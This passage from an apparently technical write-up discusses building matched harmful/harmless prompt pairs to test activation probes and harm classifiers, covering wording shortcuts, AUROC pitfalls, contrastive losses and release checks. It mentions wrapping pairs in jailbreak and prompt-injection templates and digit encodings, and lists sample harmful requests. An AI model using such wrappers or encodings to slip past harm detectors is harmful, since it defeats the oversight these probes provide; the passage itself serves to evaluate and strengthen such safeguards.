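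Learning speed gives indirect evidence that the harm pairs are harder than public datasets. With the same model, the same type of probe needed 32 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on half of the public datasets and about 920 on the harm pairs. Weaker wording cues could explain the slower learning, but so could a subtler distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Two features of the dataset could still inflate scores. First, the train-test split keeps each pair together but can separate pairs that come from the same original request, and each request yields at least 2.6 pairs on average. Holding out whole requests would be stricter. Second, some labels may be wrong. A separate check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, about 27,500, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept them all, reasoning that a harmful request with a noun swapped is still harmful.

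The flagged pairs could limit how well a harm detector scores. If 5.26% of the harmful requests were really harmless, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.974, because it could only guess on those requests. Probes on the largest model reached 0.98 or more on the fitted trend. Either the mild requests still look more harmful than their twins, or the probes pick up something in how Claude writes the harmful side. A person could check by judging a few hundred flagged pairs without seeing the labels.

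### Why pairs still leak

A set of perfectly good pairs can have a strong shortcut. Consider these four:

| Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|
| Open a neighbour's car without the key | Open my own car without the key |
| Read a colleague's email from home | Read my own email from home |
| Copy a stranger's signature onto a form | Copy my own signature onto a form |
| Track an ex's phone overnight | Track my own phone overnight |

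Only the owner changes within each pair, and the owner decides the label, but "own" occurs in every harmless request and in no harmful one. A classifier trained on any three pairs would label the fourth correctly by looking for that word. It would then label "How do I hide my own income from the tax office" harmless. Besides matching the other words within each pair, the dataset has to vary the words that change from pair to pair, and some pairs should use "own" in the harmful request.

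Small differences in word frequency also add up. Suppose 100 words each occur in 2% of the prompts in one class and 1% of those in the other, with 50 of the words more common in each class. Each word alone has an AUROC of 0.505, but if the words occur independently, a classifier that combines all 100 reaches about 0.71. The remaining differences for "never" and "own" are about this small, so a word-by-word inspection can miss differences that together let the baseline separate the classes. Learning such weak cues takes many labels, so the baseline should get as many training prompts as the probe will.

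### Why a baseline can score below 0.5

A baseline can score far below 0.5 when twins are on opposite sides of the split. For example, one pair might contain "pick a stranger's lock" (harmful) and "pick a practice lock" (harmless), and another "poison my neighbour's dog" (harmful) and "poison my garden weeds" (harmless).

Suppose the training set has the harmless prompt about the practice lock and the harmful one about the neighbour's dog, and the test set has the other two prompts. A classifier adds a point for each word that appears in the harmful training prompt and subtracts one for each word that appears in the harmless one. "Pick a stranger's lock" shares "pick", "a" and "lock" with the harmless training prompt, so it scores −3. "Poison my garden weeds" shares "poison" and "my" with the harmful one, so it scores 2. The harmless test prompt scores higher than the harmful one, so the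 AUROC is 0.

If both lock prompts are in the test set and both poison prompts are in the training set, no test word has appeared in training. Both test prompts score 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, which is the correct result for these word counts. Pairs must be kept together even if the scores can be reversed. Llorente-Saguer reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is reasonable when the direction of the scores is unknown in advance. But for a baseline with split pairs, this rule would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into a high but meaningless 0.8.

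### Reusing pairs inside longer prompts

Once a pair exists, putting both requests into the same longer text takes almost no extra work. Wu and Wei placed their pairs in 257 public jailbreak templates, such as role-play scenarios, and also used four encodings, including one that replaces letters with digits. For prompt injection, they used 65 templates of emails, web pages and other data that an AI agent might read. Both requests in a pair get the same template, so a phrase like "imagine a conversation", which might signal harm in a pooled dataset, occurs equally often in both classes.

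About a fifth of the jailbreak rows use an encoding, so their deciding words don't appear in plain text and are much harder to match against ordinary words. But a jailbreak wrapper doesn't remove a wording shortcut from a pair of requests. If "own" reveals the label of the bare request, it will also reveal the label when the request is inside a role-play template, and a fixed encoding that turns "own" into "0wn" only changes the cue's spelling.

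### Pairing disguised requests with safe ones

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, started instead from requests that hide their purpose. Their dataset, GUISE, has 900 harmful prompts spread evenly over 45 scenarios, and each harmful prompt has a matched safe one. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the harmful prompts, placing each request within a plausible task, such as writing a novel or auditing a company's security. The safe prompt keeps the setting but drops the harmful aim. People checked that the prompts in each pair shared a domain, a user role and, where possible, the main entities. They revised pairs that no longer matched or still implied the harmful aim.

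The team also tested the harmful prompts on a small model with no refusal training. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and Gemini rewrote the prompts that didn't elicit one that was. In the final set, about 90% of the prompts drew a harmful answer. This test is a useful check on the harmful label, though it ties the selection to one model's behaviour. Wu and Wei's pairs have no similar check.

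Ding and colleagues counted words and short phrases in the harmful prompts to look for obvious cues. The five most frequent words were "write", "need", "please", "provide" and "must", and no three-word phrase occurred in more than 2.4% of the prompts. The typical embedding similarity between prompts in the same category of harm was also low, at 0.16 to 0.27. These checks show that the prompts are varied and not full of trigger words.

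But these word counts, like Golchin and Wetter's, cover only the harmful prompts. In the paper's example pair, the harmful prompt takes 64 words to tell a story about a film-maker with a suspicious donor and then ask for help. Its safe counterpart is a single 22-word question about how film-makers "legitimately" build support. If other pairs follow this pattern, length alone would separate the classes well, and "legitimately" would be a shortcut like "own". One example can't settle this, but a word-count classifier and a length baseline on all 1,800 prompts would, and the paper reports neither.

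### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes how the probe learns from pairs. An ordinary probe treats each prompt as a separate example. A paired loss asks only that the harmful prompt score higher than its own twin. One common form is

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i^{\text{harm}}-x_i^{\text{safe}})}\right),$$

where $x_i^{\text{harm}}$ and $x_i^{\text{safe}}$ are the activations of the two prompts in pair $i$. Whatever adds the same amount to both activations cancels in the subtraction, so the probe gets no reward for detecting a shared topic or sentence form. The offset $b$ cancels too, which means that the paired loss can't set a threshold. That has to come from other data.

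*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a method of this kind, Contrastive Intent Probing. Its abstract reports that in a preliminary pilot study the method was substantially more robust than standard probes on harmful and benign prompts that share vocabulary, but it gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the standard probes were trained on the same pairs. If they weren't, the pairs might explain the improvement, and an ordinary probe trained on them might do just as well. Until someone compares the two on identical data, contrastive training is worth testing once the pairs are built, but it doesn't justify building them less carefully. It can't correct flaws in the pairs, since a word that appears only in the harmless prompts remains after the subtraction.

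Another approach uses extra labels instead of pairs. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains one text classifier both to label a prompt and to identify the words that explain the label. In most of the paper's comparisons, this classifier raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than one trained only on prompt labels. The paper concludes that the classifier learns context instead of superficial cues. The XSTest results alone don't establish this, because a classifier can improve on XSTest and still depend on words that XSTest doesn't contain.

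### An acceptance check before release

The final check should use baselines trained from scratch on the finished dataset. Reusing the classifier that did the filtering, or only the word list that guided the writing, would test for cues that the dataset's builders have already removed. The baselines used for a probe comparison (words and word pairs, character sequences, naive Bayes, and surface features) also work here, with sentence form added to the surface features. A sentence-embedding classifier is also worth running, but its score should be reported separately.

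Related prompts should again stay in the same fold. *They Infer What You Meant* goes further by leaving out one phrasing at a time, so that its probe can't score well by recognising a phrasing from training. It also compares the probe's score with empirical chance, which one can estimate, for example, by rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels. That comparison is worth making whenever the procedure includes choosing a layer.

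The ideal AUROC for the word, character and surface baselines is 0.5, and a practical ceiling for the strongest of them is about 0.60. Wu and Wei mark 0.60 in their chart of public datasets, none of which scores that low. If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.60 means catching about 2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while guessing would catch 1%. The test set has to be large enough to distinguish a weak shortcut from chance. With 100 prompts per class, the AUROC of a guessing classifier has a standard error of about 0.04, so a score of 0.56 could be luck. With 1,000 per class, the standard error is 0.013.

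The embedding classifier doesn't need to stay under that ceiling, because harmful and harmless requests differ in meaning, and a dataset on which no text classifier succeeds may have bad labels. The probe still has to beat the embedding classifier's score.

Paired data also allow a second measure, the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher than its twin, which can differ a lot from AUROC. Suppose a probe always scores the harmful twin 0.8 higher, but the subject of a pair shifts both scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The probe then ranks every pair correctly, yet its AUROC is only 0.71, because no single threshold reliably separates harmful from harmless prompts across subjects. The share of correctly ranked pairs matters most for studying what the model represents, while an operator needs the AUROC and the catch rate at a strict threshold.

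#### An untouched test set

At least one test set should come from other authors and be used without filtering, rewriting or balancing. XSTest and OR-Bench are good candidates because they contain benign prompts that sound alarming. The new training prompts also must not be derived from the test set. For example, AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct don't count as unseen for a model trained on Wu and Wei's pairs, because requests from all four were rewritten to make those pairs.

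The held-out set should stay unused until the end. If the builders check it after each change and keep the changes that help, they are tuning to it. Llorente-Saguer avoided this by choosing his layer on separate validation prompts drawn from the two training sources. Builders should also choose the filter's stopping point and the list of words to balance without using the held-out set.

#### Natural traffic

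A balanced test set is built so that vocabulary barely helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but in real requests "bomb" is often good evidence of harm. A word-count classifier that scores 0.55 on the balanced set may still be a useful filter in practice, and a probe trained only on balanced pairs may miss easy cases because words like "bomb" did not help it classify the training examples. Reporting scores on both the balanced set and real traffic shows how useful the baseline is in practice and how much the probe depends on keywords.

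Harmful requests are also much rarer in traffic than in a balanced set. If a probe catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones, about 99% of its flags are correct when the classes are equal in size, but only about 7% are correct when one request in 1,000 is harmful.

Harmful requests are also too rare in a sample of traffic to give a reliable estimate of the catch rate, since 10,000 requests would contain only about ten. The same sample is large enough to measure the false positive rate, because a 1% rate means about 100 flags, and people can read all of them. The threshold should come from a separate sample of the same traffic. To estimate the catch rate, one can apply that threshold to harmful requests from past incidents and to the harmful half of the balanced set, and report the two figures separately. The word-count baseline should go through the same steps with its own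 threshold. If it catches nearly as many of the past incidents as the probe but far fewer of the balanced harmful prompts, the probe's advantage is mainly on requests that avoid the usual words.
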